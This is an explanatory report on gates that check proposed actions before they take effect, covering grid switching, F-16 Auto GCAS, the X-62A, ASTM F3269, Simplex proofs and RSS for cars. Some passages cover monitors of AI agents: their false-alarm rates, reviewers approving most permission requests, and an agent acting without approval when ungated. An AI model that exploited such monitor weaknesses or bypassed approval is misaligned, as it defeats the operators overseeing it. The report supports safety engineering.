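# Risk Checks on AI-Proposed Actions Before They Take Effect in High-Stakes Systems

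## What it means to check an action before it takes effect

In many systems where a mistake can kill people, black out a city or lose large sums of money, the person or program that chooses an action cannot carry it out directly. The action takes effect only if a separate check releases it. Stock markets, power-grid control rooms and some aircraft work this way, as do a growing number of software agents, which are programs in which an AI model issues commands to other software. Each field has its own names for the parts, so this report uses one set of terms.

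The *proposer* is whatever suggests the action, such as a controller trained by machine learning, a language-model agent, an ordinary program or a person. The *proposed action* is the specific command it submits, including the target and numbers. The *gate* is a separate check that the command must pass before it reaches the equipment, account or files it would affect. The *fallback* is what the system does when the gate rejects a proposal. For example, a car may brake, a cooling plant may keep its present setting, and a control-room system may refer the decision to a person. A fallback works only while it can still keep the system within its limits. Engineers call the states where it can do so the *safe set*.

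Checking an action before it takes effect doesn't require AI. Under the *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)* of Snohomish PUD, an electric utility in Washington State, an employee who needs a motor-operated switch cleared submits a switching request, and a system operator reviews it. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, lists breakers that a dispatcher should study opening to relieve particular overloads. AI changes who or what proposes the action. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue in *Assured Autonomy* (2026) that a generative model with an external checker becomes a "proposal mechanism" whose outputs need a separate set of decision rules to govern them.

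### One proposal, from suggestion to execution

The following invented example uses the steps of a prototype gate that Rafy (2026) described in *TwinGridShield*. A maintenance crew needs to work on line A, a transmission line carrying 80 megawatts (MW). An AI system in the control room reads the work order and proposes to open (disconnect) the line. It has no credentials for the breaker and can only send the gate a command in a fixed format, with the type of action and the line's identifier.

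The gate first checks the form of the command by confirming that the action is on the permitted list and that line A exists. A command can pass this step and still be disastrous, so the gate then takes a snapshot of the grid's present state and applies the command in a network model, a computer model of the grid that predicts an action's effect. When line A opens, its 80 MW shifts at once to the remaining routes, here 50 MW to line B and 30 MW to line C. Line B would go from 60 to 110 MW, under its rating of 120, and line C from 40 to 70 MW, under its rating of 100. The gate approves the command because neither line would be overloaded and no part of the grid would lose its connection.

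Three hours later, on a hot afternoon, the AI system sends the same command. Line B now carries 85 MW, so the opening would raise its load to 135 MW, 15 MW over its rating. The gate should not approve the command, which leaves three other outcomes.

The gate can *change* the action. Here it might first shift generation to take 20 MW off line B, then open line A, leaving B at 115. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a gate of this type. When a proposed action would overload a line, the gate searches a small, precomputed set of corrective actions and picks the safe one that changes the fewest controls from the proposal. Changing the action works better for commands that can be adjusted by degrees, such as a steering angle, than for switching. Opening a different line might keep the grid safe but would leave the crew next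 to a live conductor.

The gate can *reject* the action, in which case line A stays closed. Some designs also send back the reason so that the agent can use what the gate computed. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a software-agent system that returns a flagged proposal to the agent with feedback. The agent may then revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts.

It can also *escalate* the proposal to a person or a more trusted system. In Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), the gate rejects a grid request and sends it to a human operator along with the check it failed. Rafy's gate similarly returns no action, a list of the broken limits and a referral. The outcomes can therefore combine, and real designs vary more than these four categories. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that "allow" and "deny" are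 too few for AI agents and proposes six more responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. Most of these are ways of changing, delaying or escalating a proposal, but rollback is a different kind of control because it undoes an action that has already happened.

An approval can also go out of date before the action takes effect. If the operator's crew is late and the breaker opens three hours after the first check, the approval is based on grid conditions from three hours earlier. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "execution boundary" as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. Before that point, evidence can expire, conditions can change, or someone can alter the action after the decision. The paper's solution is a permission that covers one exact action and works only once, and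 the system validates it again at the moment of use. In a test with simulated money transfers, 32 processes tried to use the same permission simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) applies the same idea to a grid control room, where an operator's approval holds for a single user, session, tool and set of arguments.

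### Model testing, monitoring and access control

People in AI usually say "pre-deployment" of tests that a developer runs before releasing a model. Here it means before the action takes effect. The two kinds of check produce different information. Testing gives an average over cases that somebody chose in advance, while a gate gives a verdict on one command in the state the system is in now. Mylonas and colleagues report figures of both sorts. Their main AI model, working on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid, completed 93.7% of the benchmark tasks, which is useful to know when choosing a model and tells an operator nothing about whether the next command belongs to the other 6.3%. Their gate dealt with commands one at a time. In 1,416 runs with four language models, no action with side effects ran without an operator's approval, and the enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds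 per request. Without the gate, the same model went ahead in all 45 runs that required approval. (This gate makes sure that an operator decides. It does not work out whether the operator's decision is safe.)

Monitoring happens after an action has taken effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such agents, distinguishes approval before execution from review after execution, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before letting it continue. Review after execution takes fewer resources and works well for a draft document or a change to a copy of some code. In the line A example, the reviewer would learn that line B had overloaded only when the alarms went off.

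Access control is the easiest to confuse with a gate, because both end in a yes or a no. As Tallam describes it, access control determines whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. In the invented case, the answer is the same at both times of day. The AI system may propose opening line A, and the operator may order it. Only the load on line B has changed, and no list of permissions contains that load. Rafy makes this point about grids in general, and adds that a check on physical consequences cannot establish that the operator's purpose is legitimate. An intruder who asked to open a lightly loaded line would pass such a check, so a system needs both access control and a gate.

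In software, the boundary between authorization and a risk check is not always sharp. As Wu and colleagues note, some authorization systems can examine the exact parameters of a request, and a rule such as "no transfer above $10,000" already limits the consequences of an action. A check counts as a risk check if its decision depends on what the action will do in present conditions.

### Two kinds of error

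A gate can err by approving a harmful action (an *unsafe approval*) or by blocking a harmless one (a *false rejection*). The unsafe-approval rate is the share of harmful proposals that the gate approves, and the false-rejection rate is the share of harmless proposals that it blocks. Xia uses both rates to compare grid gates, and judges harm by what happens on the true grid, which in that study is a simulated one hidden from the gate. If harm were judged by the gate's own predictions instead, the gate would always appear to make no errors.

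The denominators need attention. An unsafe-approval rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of approved actions are harmful. Suppose a gate receives 1,000,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful, and has an unsafe-approval rate of 5% and a false-rejection rate of 1%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

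Without a gate, one in 10,000 actions that take effect is harmful. With one, the rate falls twentyfold, to about one in 198,000. But only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, so anyone investigating them will find more than a hundred false alarms for each real one.

In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *u* the unsafe-approval rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, the share of alarms that are real is

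*p*(1 − *u*) / [*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When *p* is tiny, the share depends mainly on *f*. Catching all 100 harmful proposals would raise it only to 0.99%, while cutting false rejections from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. The fallacy is to judge a detector by its high accuracy and ignore how rare its target is.

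Published figures for AI monitors therefore mean little without the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a language model judging the conduct of AI agents caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the rest. On a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were real, compared with 9% for a cruder pattern-matching guard. If the language model screened the million proposals above, where one in 10,000 is harmful, the same formula shows that fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise unethical actions before they happen, assumed a base rate of 8%. Under thresholds it called lenient, a model could miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases and had to be right in at least 70% of its warnings. No model it evaluated met both thresholds.

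The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens after the action is blocked. If a blocked software agent finds another route, 9,999 needless blocks may be acceptable in exchange for stopping 95 harmful commands. In a physical system, blocking an action can also cause harm. The breakers on PJM's list are there because opening them can relieve an overload, and a gate that wrongly blocks such a command leaves the overload in place.

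At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,094 alarms would take a person about 840 hours, and reviewers become less attentive as they go. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that replaced one of the requests partway through the session. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were working on a practice project and were not certified grid operators, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells. But if the people who received the 95 true alarms caught 13.6% of them, they would stop 13 harmful actions and approve 82. With the five that the gate missed, 87 of the 100 harmful actions would take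 effect, so the system's unsafe-approval rate would be 87%, compared with 5% for the gate alone.

### Why the pattern appeals for learned systems

Nobody can yet prove much about most learned controllers. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of methods, and its entry for model-free reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error without a model of the system it controls, is "none intrinsic". A gate offers a way around this problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the aviation version of the pattern, explains that the safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller because it has no performance goals to meet. The mechanism does not get harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and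 engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller, for example by retraining it. A separate, conventional gate also lets a language model propose actions without making safety decisions, which fits official advice. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance on industrial control systems published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and seven partners, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

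Hobbs and colleagues add that such a mechanism should increase confidence in a system but cannot replace having some confidence in the controller. One reason is that a gate's measured error rate depends on what is proposed to it. An unsafe-approval rate of 5%, for example, is an average over the harmful proposals in the test. If a larger share of a retrained model's mistakes are the kind the gate tends to miss, the rate rises even though the gate has not changed. By contrast, a proof that the gate never releases an action outside certain limits holds for any proposer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

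## Aircraft: a trusted recovery around an untrusted pilot or program

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a gate that takes control from the pilot when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then hands control back. The proposer is the human pilot, and engineers cannot verify a pilot any more than they can verify a neural network, since people faint, lose track of which way is up, or look at a target for too long. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of the service's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

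### A recovery at the last moment

Throughout a flight, the software predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery now. The recovery is a roll to bring the wings level, then a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). As Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, the software predicts the path from the aircraft's GPS position and altitude and compares it with an onboard terrain map. While the path clears the ground, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. When the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system carries out the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is safe. The pilot can override the system.

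The power-grid gate in the line A example predicted the effect of the proposed command. Auto GCAS cannot predict what the pilot will do over the next few seconds, so it predicts the effect of its own fallback and starts that fallback just before it would no longer work.

The harder the gate can pull up, the later it can step in. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and a steady 250 metres per second (about 560 mph). Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, levelling out takes about 450 metres of height at 5 g and about 1,640 metres at 2 g. A gate limited to 2 g would therefore have to step in more than three times higher, where a fighter pilot may well be diving on purpose. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) likewise conclude from NASA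 studies and military experience that, to avoid needless activations, the system should pull about as hard as a pilot would. Autopilots on civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g, but early flight tests suggest that a gate can partly make up for this by checking several escape paths instead of one.

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
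2. *Do not interfere.* It must leave pilots free to fly low, fight and keep close formation, and activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

A crash-prevention system has a reason to put preventing crashes last. LeClair and colleagues point out that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off too easily, and a gate that the pilot has switched off lets every action through. Testers therefore look for false rejections as well as missed dives. When two US Navy squadrons evaluated a similar system on older F/A-18s, one flew 16 flights over desert and mountains to make sure that it did not activate falsely, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

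The Air Force nearly went without Auto GCAS. Shapiro writes that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the service halted the programme because of an analysis of past crashes. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not accounted for flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Development testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Even if the tests were typical of real emergencies, this strong record rules out only failure rates above about one in 560 (at 95% confidence).

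The best-known save came in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues report that a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out warnings, and the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Shapiro that he could not tell at first whether the system or a revived student had recovered the aircraft, but the cockpit recording showed that it was the system.

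Warnings alone could not have saved this pilot. As of The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy's newer F/A-18s still had a system that only warned pilots. The Navy acknowledged in its budget request that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades.

In 2022 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist still gave that total in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. The F-22 figure is less certain. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three saves, citing a separate Defense Department analysis. In one disputed case in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending toward the sea at 9,400 feet per minute. The system sounded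 an alert, and the pilot pulled up without further help. The Air Force Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot had probably not noticed the descent before the alert.

Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. It also leaves out the crashes the system failed to stop and the times it intervened needlessly, so nobody can calculate either of the gate's error rates from it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but doesn't explain how the laboratory arrived at the figure.

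### Calculating the last moment

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which engineers put a trusted monitor and fallback around a controller they cannot fully verify. In one version, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system until a monitor finds that a safety condition no longer holds, and then a simpler, trusted controller takes over. A 1998 paper that Lui Sha co-wrote presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control software safely while the system runs. Sha explained the reasoning behind the architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

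The design works only if the monitor acts early enough. Hobbs and colleagues show how to calculate the deadline for a car driving straight at a wall. Suppose the car is *d* metres from the wall and moving at *v* metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by *a* metres per second each second. It takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so its stopping distance is

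(*v*/2) × (*v*/*a*) = *v*²/(2*a*).

The car misses the wall if this distance is no greater than *d*. The highest safe speed is therefore

*v* = √(2*ad*).

At 50 metres, with braking of 1 m/s², the answer is √100, or 10 m/s. A car doing 12 m/s at the same point needs 72 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it has already left the safe set. The gate's job is to keep the car inside the safe set, which it can do because a car that brakes in time stays in the safe set until it stops. (This is also why safety can carry over from one action to the next.)

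The formula assumes that the brakes come on the instant the car reaches the boundary. If the gate checks only every half second, and the proposer may accelerate at 1 m/s² between checks, the gate must intervene at about 9.0 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

In the wall example, an engineer can work out the whole safe set in advance, and the gate only has to compare the car's speed with the limit for its distance from the wall. An aircraft over mountains has many more variables. Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for computing safe sets in advance don't generally scale to complex systems and may leave out many safe states. A gate that used such an incomplete set would reject harmless commands.

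The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the present state and check whether it stays within the limits, as Auto GCAS does on the F-16. The simulation has to end in a state the system can safely maintain, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling over clear ground. Simulation works better than the first method when the surroundings change, but it gets less accurate the further ahead it runs. Both methods rely on a model of the vehicle, and if the real vehicle behaves very differently, the guarantee no longer holds. The F-22 uses a simpler rule than the F-16. According to Popular Science, its pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as the floor whatever the terrain below.

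### Taking over or adjusting the command

When a gate has to act, it can switch to the fallback or change the command just enough to make it safe. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 9 m/s, the gate checks once a second, and the proposer asks to accelerate at 1 m/s². One second later the car would be 40.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, where the highest safe speed is 9 m/s. A gate that switches would apply full braking, slowing the car to 8 m/s. A gate that adjusts would allow the largest acceleration that keeps the car in the safe set, about 0.05 m/s², so the car's speed would barely change.

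Switching is simpler, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that a system near the boundary may flip back and forth between the two controllers. A car that alternates between cruising and full braking wears out its parts and alarms its passengers. Designers can avoid this by keeping the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. Adjusting the command is smoother, but typically requires the gate to solve an optimisation problem. Auto GCAS uses switching, which discards little of value from the original command when the pilot is unconscious.

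### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental control systems. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning programs fly it. The Air Current reports that the aircraft kept its "safety trips", a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, called the AI programs "completely unproven robots" but said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

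The programme culminated in September 2023 with mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots, who could disengage the AI independently, never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. However, a safety trip works without the pilot touching the switch, and Kohler gives no count of trips, so the AI may never have approached a limit, or the trips may have caught it several times. Since a pilot can react to a danger that no preset limit covers, the fact that the pilots never used the switch suggests that nothing dangerous got past the trips.

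The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights but left unchanged the safety trips, which keep the aircraft within a safe flight envelope. A manoeuvre within that envelope can still break an instruction, for example by taking the aircraft outside its assigned area. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested extra safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by their users. The same tests put an outside supplier's AI agent on the aircraft. Kohler describes the purpose of the rules but not how well they worked.

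### What the ASTM standard requires

Developers who want to use this design on a civil aircraft, particularly a drone, can follow standard F3269-21, ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM is a private standards organisation. It calls the proposer the "complex function", a term that covers any hardware or software, including machine learning, that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. The standard also allows a person to serve as either the complex function or the recovery function, so its terms fit both of the military examples:

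| ASTM's term | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Human pilot | Machine-learning controller |
| Safety monitor | Compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map | Compares the aircraft's state with over 200 limits |
| Recovery function | Rolls the wings level and climbs at 5 g | Stabilises the aircraft, then the safety pilot takes over |

The monitor must continuously evaluate the aircraft or the complex function and choose which source of commands to use. The switch passes on commands from that source alone, and the recovery function must generate commands intended to keep the aircraft within acceptable limits. All three must be "assured", meaning the developer has enough evidence that they meet the level of rigour required by a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The complex function doesn't need the same evidence, and one benefit ASTM lists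 is that developers can keep revising it after certification.

ASTM distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. In the car example, the limit is the wall and the threshold is the highest safe speed, minus an allowance for delay. The standard's first edition, from 2017, says the allowance must cover the time needed to process the sensor data, reach a decision, and start and complete the recovery. It also advises that repeated recoveries in a single flight may mean the complex function is not working properly.

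The design protects the aircraft only when the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can fix it. Both need good data, so ASTM adds an "input manager" that must validate sensor readings before the other trusted parts use them. One method is to check independent measurements against a model of how the aircraft behaves. An automatic system that acts on a false reading can itself cause a crash, as the 737 MAX accidents showed.

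### NASA's proof of the switching design

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to verify the logic of the Simplex architecture. They proved that the whole system always stays safe if it meets three conditions:

1. It starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback is able to take over.
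2. Between one check and the next, the untrusted controller cannot make the system unsafe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the fallback is still able to take over.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The proof relies on limits on what the untrusted controller can make the aircraft do between checks, such as a top speed, but not on how the controller chooses its actions.

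In one of the NASA examples, two drones fly straight at each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. To gain a sideways separation of *D* with acceleration *A*, it needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. Meanwhile the drones are closing at up to twice the top speed *V*. If the monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the fallback must take over unless the gap is greater than

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

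With a required separation of 50 metres, a top speed of 15 m/s and sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the gap has to be 230 metres if the monitor checks once a second, and 203 metres if it checks ten times a second. Less frequent checks therefore mean more interventions, and if the checks are too far apart, the proof fails. In another example, where one drone follows another, the team discovered while working on the proof that they had to set an upper limit on the time between checks.

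These are simplified cases. The calculation for the two drones leaves out wind and sensor error and assumes that the other drone stays on its course. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of using run-time assurance in an industrial-scale system. Their proof rules out a flaw in the switching logic, but the developer of a real drone still has to show that its sensors, brakes and fallback behave as the proof assumes.

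### What regulators accept

Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines "extremely improbable" as one event in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so test flights alone could never show that a neural network meets that standard. A trusted fallback reduces the problem, but regulators still have to decide how much to rely on the fallback.

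The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed the learned part in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze, in systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not models that continue to learn in flight. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It sets out how to develop ways of approving AI, but doesn't itself give manufacturers a way to get AI approved.

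LeClair and colleagues propose a more conventional route for getting Auto GCAS onto light aircraft, although their report is not FAA policy. The gate would be separate from an already certified autopilot and send it commands. The autopilot would carry these out only at its normal rates, so a faulty gate could cause a wrong manoeuvre but not a violent one. The pilot could also disconnect it at once. In a trial of 53 flights, NASA software intended to follow the ASTM design avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and produced few needless activations, but the trial also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

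A gate that can take control of an aircraft may cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. LeClair and colleagues argue that regulators should accept a small risk of this, as they already do for the systems that help airliners avoid one another. They borrow the *risk ratio* from those systems, which is the risk of a collision when the system is in use divided by the risk when it is not. Suppose that 100 aircraft would have crashed without the gate. With it, ten of them still crash, along with one that would have been fine. The risk ratio is 11/100, or 0.11, and the regulator has accepted one new crash to prevent 90.

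## Cars: safe distances that depend on what other drivers do

The car in the last section was driving toward a wall, so its highest safe speed depended only on its distance from the wall and its own brakes. On a road, the obstacle is usually another vehicle, and whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on what that vehicle's driver does next. Engineers designing a gate for a driverless car must therefore decide what to assume about how other drivers will behave.

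The proposer here is the *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners are now neural networks trained on recordings of human driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for judging a planner's choices regardless of how it makes them. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

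Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car should never cause a crash, and should be cautious enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS can't guarantee that the car will never be hit. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't prevent all of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: the car should not hit another from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on its right of way, should take care where it can't see, and should avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

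### The minimum following distance

To avoid hitting someone from behind, a car needs enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the rear car takes a moment to respond, that it may be speeding up during that moment, and that its brakes may be weaker than those of the car in front. The minimum distance is then

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*),

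or zero if the result is negative, where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car,
- *t* is the rear car's response time,
- *a* is the most the rear car can accelerate during that time,
- *b* is the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve, and
- *c* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

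Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (67 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². By the time the rear car brakes, it may be doing 31.5 m/s.

| | Rear car sure to brake at 4 m/s² | Rear car sure to brake at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 15.4 m | 15.4 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 124.0 m | 82.7 m |
| Front car, while braking | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
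| Minimum distance | about 83 m | about 42 m |

If the planner in the car with the better brakes proposes a lane change that would leave the car 35 metres behind another at this speed, the gate should block it. If the lane change would also put the car in front of another vehicle, the gate can apply the formula again with that vehicle as the rear car.

A gap can also become too short even when the planner has made no mistake. RSS then prescribes a fallback called the "proper response". Once the response time is over, the car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the proper response as the trusted controller in the Simplex architecture from the last section. The planner regains control once the car meets the distance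 condition with an added margin.

The proof assumes that the gap is safe when the car sets off. The gap must then shrink to the minimum before it can reach zero, and at the minimum, by definition, the proper response still prevents a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies again from there. In traffic, the gate can calculate the car's acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest, so it doesn't have to predict how the vehicles will interact.

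### When the assumptions are wrong

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *c* and the rear car brakes at least as hard as *b*. In the example with the 42-metre gap, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that follows the rule perfectly can still hit it at about 11.6 m/s (26 mph) in the worst case the formula allows for. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but a wet road cuts the rear car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the impact in that worst case is at about 18 m/s (41 mph).

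Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in a project funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They list many ways its assumptions can fail: the driver ahead may have fitted better tyres, a boulder may stop the front car faster than any brakes could, or the rear car's brakes may be overheated. They also found a case the formula misses and added a term to cover it. The original formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car has the better brakes. If the rear car does, the cars can collide partway through braking even though the rear car would have stopped further back. In the example above, if the front car could brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the original formula would give a minimum distance of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres.

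A designer could try to choose values so extreme that no driver could violate the assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if *c* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. For the car with the better brakes, that increases the gap from 42 to 98 metres. If every car were five metres long and kept this gap, a lane's capacity would fall from about 2,300 cars an hour to about 1,050.

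The possibility of ice can greatly increase the distance a car needs to keep. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum distances for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking conditions, and the results ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. The longest was for a car that might be on ice behind one with excellent grip. Drivers would not accept that gap on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues also say that traffic would be gridlocked 24 hours a day if cars assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle.

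One solution is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and use separate limits for each. Engineers can then prove that the distance rule holds within each set. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set. If a ball rolled into the street, for example, the car would switch to limits that assume a child is following the ball.

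### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the values. IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, took on part of that work in standard 2846, published in April 2022. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

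The standard lists, for common situations, which aspects of other people's movement a safety model must put a limit on. For a car following another vehicle, the limit is on how hard the vehicle in front may brake. For a pedestrian near a crossing, the list includes top speed and response time. The standard gives the limits as symbols, and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding their values.

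The maximum pedestrian speed used in a gate's calculations can decide whether a car may move at all. IEEE's review of earlier research found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 m/s in one study and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter, in others. A pedestrian three metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the walking speed and a quarter of a second at the running speed. If the calculations treated everyone on the pavement as about to sprint into the road, a car with a half-second response time could never drive past them.

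IEEE found only two such assumptions in existing regulations. A United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and a German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure in the example would lengthen the gap from 42 metres to 53 metres.

A car that meets the standard can still misjudge where the other vehicle is. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

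### Tests with learned planners

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, add a gate based partly on RSS to TransFuser v6, a neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Five rules set limits on the throttle, brakes and steering, and the gate replaces any command outside those limits with the nearest one within them. The following-distance rule has no allowance for acceleration during the response time. Omitting this allowance would cut the 42-metre gap to 34 metres. Instead, the gate generally blocks the throttle when an obstacle is on the planned path, unless it is clearly pulling away.

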